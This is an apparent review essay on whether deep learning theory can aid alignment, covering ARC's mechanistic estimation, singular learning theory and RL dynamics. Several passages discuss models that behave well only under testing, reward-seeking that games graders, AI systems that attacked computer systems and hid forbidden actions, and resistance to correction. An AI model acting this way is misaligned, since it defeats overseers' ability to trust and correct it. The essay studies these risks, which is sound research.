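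The estimator must also be "mechanistic," which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a crude analysis suggests that a network outputs 0 on average, but 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would adjust only for the 100 inputs it checked, out of perhaps $2^{100}$, so its estimate would stay very near 0 until it was given a structural explanation for the pattern. This matters for alignment because a model might behave well only in tests.

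To rule out explanations that simply state the answer, ARC's official version requires the same explanation to work for randomly chosen questions about the network. Another version requires finding the explanation to take no longer than training did. Winer expects this to involve watching the training process, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled until its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Someone who sees only the finished weights might face a similar problem.

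### Random networks

ARC first tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs in small trained transformers. *Low probability estimation* reports that methods that used the network's internals beat naive sampling. The team then moved to random networks to develop the theory.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Theories of infinitely wide networks, including mean-field theory, usually average over the weights. Wu and colleagues instead take the weights of one particular network and estimate its average output over all inputs.

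When the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the average output of a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can be computed exactly, without sampling. If a unit's incoming weights are 3 and 4, its summed input is Gaussian with standard deviation 5, and its average output is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 2. Multiplying each unit's average by its outgoing weight and adding the results gives the network's average output.

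A second hidden layer is harder, because its inputs are no longer Gaussian. The method therefore carries the means and covariances of each layer's activations forward to the next. If needed, it also carries higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a Gaussian. With cumulants up to order $K$, the squared error shrinks like $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ grows.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the best version of their method reaches a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, while sampling takes $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem covers polynomial units and requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be at most of order $1/n^2$. In experiments on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, its most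 detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on steps that add little to that count.

The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples take, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30 percent. Sampling with that much computation would usually produce no such event. Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent, perhaps because the method's guarantees hold only for random weights.

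*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares this result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate as training adds structure to the network, which Hilton expects to be much harder.

Even the base case is unfinished, because the methods break down in deep networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invited outsiders to improve them. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, gives each entry random networks with eight hidden layers of 256 units and enough computation to run each network about 32,000 times. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, so the contest can test ARC's expectation that the best methods avoid sampling entirely. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* lists $100,000 in prizes for the second phase,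 on top of $50,000 for the first. The second phase closed in September 2026.

### Trained networks with a few dozen weights

*AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. One network with ten weights does this for lists of two numbers. ARC's researchers analyzed its weights and calculated that it should fail about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a few operations, while estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

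ARC also has a test, called surprise accounting, for whether an explanation is complete. An explanation relies on facts about the weights that would be unlikely by chance, and the test measures in bits how unlikely each fact is. For the ten-weight network, the signs and rough sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, four comparisons between coefficients add 4, and two near-equalities, each accurate to one part in 2,048, add 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly no more than training needed to select this network, so ARC counts it as fully understood. A long list of separately checked cases would fail this test for a deeper network, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth.

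One network that ARC studied has 32 weights and gets 98.5 percent of three-number lists right. The researchers think they more or less understand it, and their estimates of its accuracy roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The next network they studied closely has 432 weights and gets 95.3 percent of ten-number lists right. They worked out what five of its 16 hidden units do, which is mostly to keep track of the largest number so far. Using the same idea, they built a larger network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time. But they could not turn this partial understanding into a good estimate of the original network's accuracy. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling on this 432-weight network. The smallest GPT-2 has nearly 300,000 times as many weights.

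### What an explanation may take for granted

In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended three critical posts by David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC until January 2025 and had become very skeptical of its plans. Matolcsi worried mainly about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and an explanation of the model should take this as given. But it must not take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, because the good behavior could be deceptive.

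A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search for the best explanation of the model might then use its computing time rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the model that matter for safety. Matolcsi saw no good plan for directing the search.

Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC's position had changed, and that ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, such as a chess program playing a known opponent. If losing its queen makes the program 96 percent less likely to win, the estimator should be able to derive that figure from the weights and the rules. An explanation may assume facts only about outside data, and these should be the simplest facts that account for the model's performance. For example, it may assume that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack" in text. The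 claim that a particular model always behaves well would be a poor choice because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

This rule is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticized, but it is also stricter, and ARC hasn't shown that it works for any trained network of realistic size. Winer concedes that ARC does not fully understand any nontrivial case of using a network's structure to improve an estimate, and writes that continued failure would be "a huge red flag."

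Christiano left ARC to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and returned as executive director in 2026, with Hilton as vice president of research. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board and that he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The riskier of ARC's two main assumptions is that explaining a behavior is not much harder than producing it by training, and Christiano thinks this is more likely false than true. If the approach fails, he sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. Few other formal programs have a test that could fail so soon.

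### Counting the weights that work

Singular learning theory has the less ambitious aim of describing how many other settings of a network's weights would do almost as well. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory from the late 1990s for models in which many weight settings give the same function. Timaeus, a nonprofit founded in 2023, applies it to alignment.

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all settings $w$ according to a prior $\varphi(w)$ and how well each one fits $n$ examples. The central quantity is the free energy,

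$$F_n=-\ln\int e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw\;\approx\;nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\ln n,$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on the examples, $w_0$ is the best setting, and $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. The approximation ignores smaller terms. Applied to separate regions of weights, the formula implies that the learner puts most of its belief in the region with the lowest free energy.

The second term, $\lambda\ln n$, comes from the share of settings whose loss is close to the minimum. The share within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^\lambda$ as $\epsilon$ falls. With $n$ examples, the learner can rule out settings whose loss is more than about $1/n$ above the minimum, which leaves a share of about $n^{-\lambda}$. The second term is minus the logarithm of that share.

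In a regular model with $d$ parameters, the loss rises like a bowl in every direction and $\lambda=d/2$. Take two weights between −1 and 1 with loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$. The settings with loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is $w_1^2w_2^2$ instead, it is zero whenever either weight is zero, and the good settings form a cross along the two axes. They make up a share

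$$\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\Big(1+\ln\frac{1}{\sqrt{\epsilon}}\Big)$$

of the square. Apart from the logarithm, this shrinks like $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/2$. For $\epsilon=0.0001$, the cross covers 5.6 percent of the square and the disc only 0.008 percent.

The second loss arises when a network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and the correct output is always zero. Large networks have many such redundancies. For example, a unit's incoming weights have no effect if its outgoing weights are zero. A network's $\lambda$ can therefore be far below half its parameter count.

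Watanabe proved that when a Bayesian learner averages its predictions over all parameter settings, its expected loss on new data after $n$ training examples exceeds the minimum by about $\lambda/n$. So a model with far more parameters than examples can still predict well if $\lambda$ is small. Watanabe had the main results before 2012, but they didn't establish how small $\lambda$ is for a deep network trained on photographs. Like the PAC-Bayes bounds, they were consistent with the success of large networks but didn't predict it.

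The formula also describes a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 higher than another but a $\lambda$ lower by 10. The simpler solution has the lower free energy until $0.001n$ exceeds $10\ln n$, at about 117,000 examples. After that, the learner switches to the more accurate one. Alignment researchers care about such switches because a model might change how it solves a task with little visible change in its performance.

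### Estimating λ in language models

Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a language model. Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed an estimate in 2023 that uses only the weights near the trained setting $w^*$. It adds random noise to gradient descent, pulls the weights back toward $w^*$ so they don't wander off, and measures how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\ln n}\Big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\Big).$$

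The noise is scaled so that each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to the estimate. Flatter directions, along which the loss barely rises, add less.

Miki Aoyagi derived the exact learning coefficient for deep linear networks. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates agreed well with it in networks of up to 100 million parameters. No such check exists for transformers, and the estimates depend on the step size and on how strongly the sampler pulls the weights back toward their trained values. Comparing estimates from different stages of a model's training is probably safer than relying on a single value.

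In 2025 Einar Urdshals and colleagues found that these estimates closely tracked how far they could compress the Pythia language models, for instance by storing each weight less precisely. This links the theory to the file-size bounds and to Wilson's open question about why trained networks compress so well. If large areas of weight space work equally well, a short, imprecise description of the weights is enough. The theory doesn't yet explain why training ends up in such areas.

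### Predictions and the argument about gradient descent

Several groups have derived predictions from the theory and tested them. Jin Hwa Lee and colleagues (2025) predicted that the influence of one training example on another could reverse during training and peak sharply when a network moves between stages. An example about robins might at first help a network learn about salmon, because both are animals, and later hinder it as the network learns to tell them apart. The researchers confirmed the predictions in a toy network and saw the same effects in language models.

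Chris Elliott and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning in 2026. It predicted that an agent would move from simple policies with low reward to complex ones with high reward, and the estimated $\lambda$ jumped as performance improved in a small grid world. The same year, George Wang and Daniel Murfet calculated which training data to emphasize to speed up or delay the development of a particular circuit in a small language model, and the circuit's development changed as intended. They also steered a network toward one of two methods for checking whether parentheses match, although both fitted the training data perfectly.

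The experiment with parentheses comes closest to what alignment needs, because it controlled how a network behaves on new inputs when the training data was consistent with more than one behavior. But the models were small, and most of the predictions were about the direction of a change, not its size. Other theories also predict that networks learn in stages, so finding stages is weak evidence for this one.

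Critics question whether a Bayesian theory applies to gradient descent at all. A Bayesian learner compares every setting of the weights, while gradient descent follows one path from one starting point. The training method can matter a great deal. Caruana and colleagues found that conjugate gradient overfitted badly and backpropagation didn't, although the Bayesian answer would have been the same for both. But in 2021 Chris Mingard and colleagues found that, on small image tasks, gradient descent reached a given function about as often as its Bayesian probability implied. The theory may therefore approximate some training methods well and others poorly, and nobody can yet say in advance which.

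Joar Skalse raised a different objection in 2023. A low $\lambda$ means that many settings of the weights produce a function, but that function may still generalize badly. Someone could design a network whose most common functions generalize terribly, and the free-energy formula would still hold. This is a good objection to treating the theory as a full explanation of generalization, but it matters less if the aim is to detect changes inside a network.

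### Which habits reinforcement learning spreads

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, which makes successful behavior more likely. Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a mathematical framework for this process, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026). The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, or working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

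A simple model shows why this might happen. Suppose a behavior that always earns a reward has a small probability $p$, and everything else the model does fails. Basic policy-gradient training raises the log-odds of the behavior at a rate proportional to $p$, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt}\approx p^2,$$

with time measured in suitable units. The behavior then becomes common after a time of about $1/p$. Now suppose there are $K$ environments, each with its own trick that the model tries once in 100 attempts. It tries reward-seeking only once in 10,000 attempts, but reward-seeking works everywhere. Training strengthens each trick only in its own environment, so the tricks take a total time of $100K$ to catch on, whereas reward-seeking takes 10,000 however many environments there are. With ten environments the tricks win easily. With more than 100, reward-seeking spreads first.

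*Physics of RL* studies a related toy model and also finds that enough variety lets reward-seeking win even when it starts out very rare. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly straight on logarithmic axes, as in the simple model above.

These predictions concern which habit becomes dominant, and real training can produce more than two. Careful reasoning and honest work on the task are also useful in many environments, so more varied environments should strengthen them too. Variety favors reward-seeking over these habits only if reward-seeking earns more reward or is common enough at the start. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same amount of compute but different numbers of environments, then measure how strongly each copy's behavior is aimed at satisfying its grader. Like μP, this theory concerns something engineers can set, since laboratories choose their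 training environments.

### Full explanation or quicker results

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved much of its effort to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was thinking when it acted.

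The team had also found it difficult to get a complete account of a model's mechanisms, while tools that translate internal activity into text were improving. Lindsey says Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

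Two leading teams have therefore moved away from the goal that ARC still pursues. ARC can reply that those teams wanted explanations people could read, whereas its own could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, as long as an algorithm can use them. Dropping the readability requirement removes one source of difficulty, but the 432-weight network shows that plenty remains. The teams also changed goals partly because of urgency, so their decisions are weaker evidence about what theory could achieve with more time.

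Some public money still goes to the slower work. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million, and its research agenda includes learning theory, complexity theory and interpretability. It helped fund Wu and colleagues' work on random networks.

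## Arguments from learning theory's record to alignment research

Most alignment researchers have drawn a gloomy lesson from the history of learning theory. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, writes in *Quick Paper Review* that outside three or four research groups, independent AI safety organizations gave up long ago on a theory that would explain deep learning. The reasoning usually runs something like this:

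1. Mathematical theory has seldom led deep learning. Engineers found most methods by trial and error, and theorists explained them later.
2. Formal alignment research concerns the same kind of system, and it gets less feedback about whether it is right.
3. So formal alignment research will seldom lead the work of making AI systems act as intended.

Computer vision is a favorite example. In the 1980s many researchers treated vision as applied mathematics and worked on geometry, probabilistic models and optimization. By the end of the 1990s they had largely completed the geometric analysis, but computers still couldn't reliably recognize a cat. Networks trained on huge collections of photographs later could, and they owed little to the geometry. (The geometry did turn out to be useful for other tasks, such as reconstructing a building from photographs of it.)

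The claim about feedback is also plausible. A theorist who predicts the test error of an image classifier can check the prediction in hours. Someone who proves that an AI system will still accept correction once it is more capable than its designers has nothing to check the proof against yet. But the speed of feedback varies between research programs, since debate and ARC's estimation methods both have tests that give quick results.

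### A better record than critics allow

Simon and colleagues dispute the claim that theory has failed. They argue that a theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. It is meant to predict coarse quantities, such as the loss or the best learning rate, in typical cases rather than to prove what happens in the worst case.

Simon and colleagues are optimistic partly because researchers can record every weight and gradient during training and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Another reason is that very different networks often behave alike. For example, diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can produce nearly identical images from the same starting noise even when their architectures differ. If so many systems share a behavior, a simple explanation might cover them all. However, Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence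 for networks learning similar internal representations depends partly on how researchers measure similarity.

They also answer the objection that decades of work should have produced a theory by now. They point out that deep learning's practical success is recent, that the field has attracted many people from physics and elsewhere, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. They don't expect a theory of whole language models soon, but they hope for "local theories" of particular parts of training in the meantime.

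Chan thinks learning mechanics has mostly led to more learning mechanics, which explains facts that people already knew. Chan also points out that it doesn't try to work out which algorithm a particular network has learned. Even if it succeeded, nobody could use it to audit a model, which is what many alignment researchers want a theory for.

A few days later Chan partly retracted this in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan had remembered the maximal update parameterization (μP) as the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but found on rereading the literature that Yang had built on years of earlier work. That history gives more reason to expect further progress than a single stroke of genius would, because a tradition whose results build on each other and whose predictions hold up may well produce more results. Chan now plans to point mathematically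 minded students to this tradition first.

The retraction was limited, and Chan still doubts that μP itself matters much for safety. So the premise that theory has seldom led deep learning still holds, but in a weaker form. Theory has occasionally led, and the clearest recent case made training cheaper without showing much about what networks learn.

### How much to assume about future systems

Learning theory and alignment research have not always studied the same systems. Work on agent foundations often assumed only that a future AI would maximize expected utility. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, a forum post, places this at one end of a trade-off. Assuming more about future systems gives theorists more to prove or measure, but increases the risk that the assumptions will be false. The post suggests that it is too weak to assume only that future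 systems will be "agents of some kind", and too strong to assume they will be "like the language models of 2023". It recommends assuming that they will be neural networks and looking for regularities in how networks learn.

The "sharp left turn" in its title is a feared event in which an AI's capabilities suddenly grow and the training that kept it well behaved stops working. The post's best example of a relevant regularity is a hypothesis from Max Tegmark's research group that networks learn many separate skills, the most useful first. Suppose the $k$th most useful skill contributes an amount proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ to reducing the loss. After the network has learned $n$ skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to

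$$\sum_{k>n}k^{-(1+\alpha)}\approx\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha},$$

which is a power law like the ones engineers observe. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of skills that greatly increased general ability should appear early, so a sudden jump late in training is unlikely. This is the kind of conclusion alignment researchers want, and they can test the hypothesis on existing models. But it assumes that usefulness determines the order of learning. A skill that is very useful but hard for gradient descent to find could still arrive late.

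One reader of the post defended agent foundations by arguing that human values have to survive both the arrival of very capable neural networks and whatever those networks build next. Those successors might be hand-written programs or simulated brains, which a theory of neural networks would not cover.

That is a limitation, but it doesn't seem a good reason to start with the more general theory. Trustworthy networks can help people work out a theory of their successors, and if the networks aren't trustworthy, that theory will probably come too late to be useful.

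### Whether need implies feasibility

Other defenders accept the record and argue that alignment needs theory even though capabilities research did not. An engineer whose image classifier fails can fix it and try again. That doesn't work if a model behaves well in tests only because it recognizes them as tests, or if its first serious failure leaves nobody able to correct it.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), adapted from an internal Anthropic document, Evan Hubinger considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. If he is right, the success of trial and error so far is weak evidence about the systems that matter most. The lack of feedback is a problem for both experiments and theory, so it isn't by itself a reason to prefer experiments.

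This is a good reason to want a theory, but it isn't evidence that anyone can find one. Europeans badly needed a treatment for plague in 1348 and didn't get an effective one for almost 600 years. Need can help indirectly by attracting money and talent. It can also justify working on something that will probably fail.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that trial and error won't be enough, and that a theoretical program would prevent disaster in 5 percent of those cases. The program then reduces the total risk by one percentage point. An experimental program that raises the chance of success from 90 to 92 percent in the remaining cases reduces it by 1.6 points, so it is the better choice. But if the chance that trial and error won't be enough is 40 percent, the theoretical program reduces the risk by 2 points and the experimental program by 1.2. Two people who agree about learning theory's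 record can therefore still disagree about what to work on, because they differ on how likely trial and error is to be enough.

How much theory alignment needs also depends on the goal. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) describes a common feeling that solving alignment will take a very sophisticated philosophical achievement, and rejects one version of it, that we have to build AIs we could trust to become dictators of the universe. A system can be safe with weaker guarantees if its powers are limited and people can check its work and replace it. If some kind of system needs a theory that is out of reach, the sensible response is to put off building that system.

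### Steam engines and thermodynamics

Simon and colleagues compare deep learning to the steam engine, which came before the science that explained it. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of heat engines in 1824. In modern terms, Carnot's result limits the share of heat that any engine can turn into work to

$$1-\frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}},$$

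with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and cooling water at 20 °C, the limit is about 21 percent. The engines of 1824 managed only a few percent, so the bound was loose. But it depended on temperatures, which engineers could change.

Carnot's theory of heat engines came about a century after the first practical steam engines, but it was still very useful. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine close to Carnot's ideal. His original plan proved impractical, but in 1897 the revised engine turned about 26 percent of its fuel's energy into work, more than any steam engine of the time.

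The steam engine analogy is less comforting about safety. During the century before Carnot and for decades afterwards, boiler explosions killed thousands of people, and engineers learned from the accidents. They could learn this slowly because each explosion did only local damage, whereas those who think alignment needs theory are worried about failures that would do wider damage.

Theory has trailed practice by much less in deep learning. The μP learning-rate experiments appeared about ten years after AlexNet. But ten years is still a long time in a field where labs replace their best models every few months. AI assistance will help theory catch up only if it speeds up theory more than engineering. If it makes both ten times as fast, a ten-year delay becomes a one-year delay, but engineers do ten years' worth of work in that year. Theory might speed up more, because large experiments have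 to wait for computing power and most proofs don't.

For some purposes, a theory doesn't have to come before the model it is applied to. A laboratory could train a model by trial and error and then use a theory to decide whether to release it. The theory would come too late to help build the model but early enough for safety, as long as training and testing the model were not themselves dangerous.

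### Telling good concepts from bad ones

Some defenders say that theory's main contribution is its concepts. Simon and colleagues give the example of atoms, which made it possible to ask sensible questions in nearly every other science. Chan's more recent example is simple models of "superposition", which illustrate how a network can store more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. A space of 1,000 dimensions has plenty of room for this, since two random directions typically overlap by only about 3 percent.

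Interpretability researchers used this idea to develop sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate the overlapping features. Chan reports that at least one leading laboratory uses variants of them in production, and thinks these simple models have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory.

But a precise and popular concept can still mislead people, as VC dimension did when it was applied to large networks. One useful test is whether the concept separates cases that differ in a way we care about. Description length passes this test because it differs between networks trained on real labels and networks trained on random labels, whereas VC dimension fails because it is the same for both.

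Researchers could test alignment concepts in the same way. Suppose someone proposes a measure of how willing a model is to accept correction. Another team could train pairs of models that differ in this respect, without revealing which is which, and see whether the measure identifies the one that resists. If it fails on models trained to differ, there is little reason to trust it on a model whose motives nobody knows.

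Good concepts also tend to answer some questions from outside the theory before the theory is complete. By 1939 physicists knew from the Sun's light that it is mostly hydrogen, and Hans Bethe had worked out which nuclear reactions power it. The standard model of particle physics came more than 30 years later. So it is unfair to dismiss a young theory because it can't yet explain a language model, but it is reasonable to ask which smaller question it has settled.

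### Whether the difficulty lies in the data

One reader of Chan's review suggested that theorists have been studying the wrong thing. The reader considered learning theory already fairly impressive, and took how little it explains about language models as a sign that the complexity is in their data. Similarly, knowing how a single neuron works tells us how much of a brain's ability must come from how neurons are organized. The reader pointed out that writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to derive this from the three tasks' loss functions.

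Chan replied that the random-label experiments had already shown the basic point in 2016, without the later mathematics. Chan asked why we should expect a theory of data to do better if learning theory has been of so little use. Chan also noted that the no-free-lunch theorems apply to the learner as well as the data, since a rock doesn't generalize no matter what data we give it.

Simon and colleagues think we need theories of both the data and the network, and experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this view. An image network failed on new images when it was trained on random labels instead of real ones, and a plain network did much worse than the image network on the same real data.

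A theory of data could be especially useful for alignment because developers choose the examples and environments for the later stages of a language model's training, which do much to shape its behavior, though they don't write most of the text it first learns from. A theory that predicted how changing those examples would affect the model's behavior in new situations would help engineers decide what to change. They could test a prediction by training two small models, one with the change and one without.

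### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, proving a hard theorem took experts months or years. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that it scores 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. If a shortage of proofs was holding formal alignment research back, the research should now speed up greatly.

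Most of the results that disappointed people were mathematically correct, including Baum and Haussler's theorems, the neural tangent kernel's convergence to a fixed function, the original debate theorem and the power-seeking theorems. They disappointed people because their assumptions didn't fit real networks or real debaters, or because people read more into them than they implied. A program such as Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that a formal definition of harm matches what people mean by harm. It will even accept a guarantee about a system that cannot exist, because anything follows from contradictory assumptions.

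Quick proofs from AI systems should still help people choose definitions, because deriving an absurd consequence from a definition is a good way to find out that the definition is wrong. For example, we can derive that an agent made indifferent to its shutdown button by Armstrong's method may build a machine to press the button, even though the method looks reasonable. If AI systems can find such consequences in an hour, researchers can discard bad definitions much faster. AI systems may also be able to settle conjectures that are already precise, such as those about how efficient a debate protocol can be. ARC's central conjecture isn't precise yet, because it relies on the word "mechanistic," which has no formal definition.

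Research also requires deciding which questions are worth asking, and AI systems seem to be much worse at this than at proofs. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements with a partner and then revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals to which a researcher had confidently given clearly different scores. Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing.

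The test is small, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points for each model, and Baig and colleagues used only empirical proposals. It also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

Before discussion, human researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. Discussion raised agreement to 68 percent for judgments they felt strongly about, and the 77 percent figure also depends on leaving out close calls. Good judgment about research directions is therefore scarce among people too, or at least hard to recognize.

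Models do much better when they can measure their results. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures that benchmarks already measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting from the researchers' ideas didn't help the agents.

Without such feedback, the results are closer to those of TASTE. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models propose research based on the literature up to 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This is an imperfect test of good judgment, since the research people publish isn't always the research they should have done.

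A model gets immediate feedback on a proof, because a computer can check it, but not on a definition. The likely result is many more correct theorems about alignment, without a matching improvement in anyone's ability to tell which ones matter.

Developers could try to train models to be better at conceptual reasoning, the kind of thinking people need when they can neither run an experiment nor write a proof, but that may be risky. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that AI systems are safe today in large part because they are relatively weak at such reasoning, and that improving it would help a slightly misaligned model become a coherent schemer. Others expect the benefit to safety research to outweigh this danger.

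### How much the record can support

Even a uniformly bad record for learning theory would contain few cases. Suppose we count ten theories of deep learning, one of which changed practice. If we initially considered every underlying success rate equally likely, these ten cases would give a 95 percent credible interval of about 2 to 41 percent for that rate. The real uncertainty is greater, because the cases are not independent. VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and many of the later norm-based bounds all rely on uniform convergence, so we could count them as three failures or as one.

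Critics and defenders of theory also choose their examples selectively. Critics remember the random-label experiments because the result was striking, while successful theory tends to become routine. Few engineers think of a held-out test set as an application of Hoeffding's inequality. Defenders pick thermodynamics and cryptography out of the whole history of science. A low success rate for theory also means little without a comparison. Most experimental ideas in machine learning fail too, and we don't have a good count of how many years of work each kind of success has required.

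The two fields also judge success differently. Engineers mostly wanted better average performance, so a theory had to beat tuning, which was already quite good. Alignment researchers want to avoid rare and severe failures, for which there may be no tuned baseline. A theorem that rules out a whole class of oversight methods could be valuable to them even if it never changed a training run. But a safety guarantee also has to hold in situations nobody has tested. Engineers could see that μP's learning rates worked, so it was useful even though its derivation describes only the beginning of training. Researchers couldn't check a guarantee that way if the failure it is meant to prevent has never happened.
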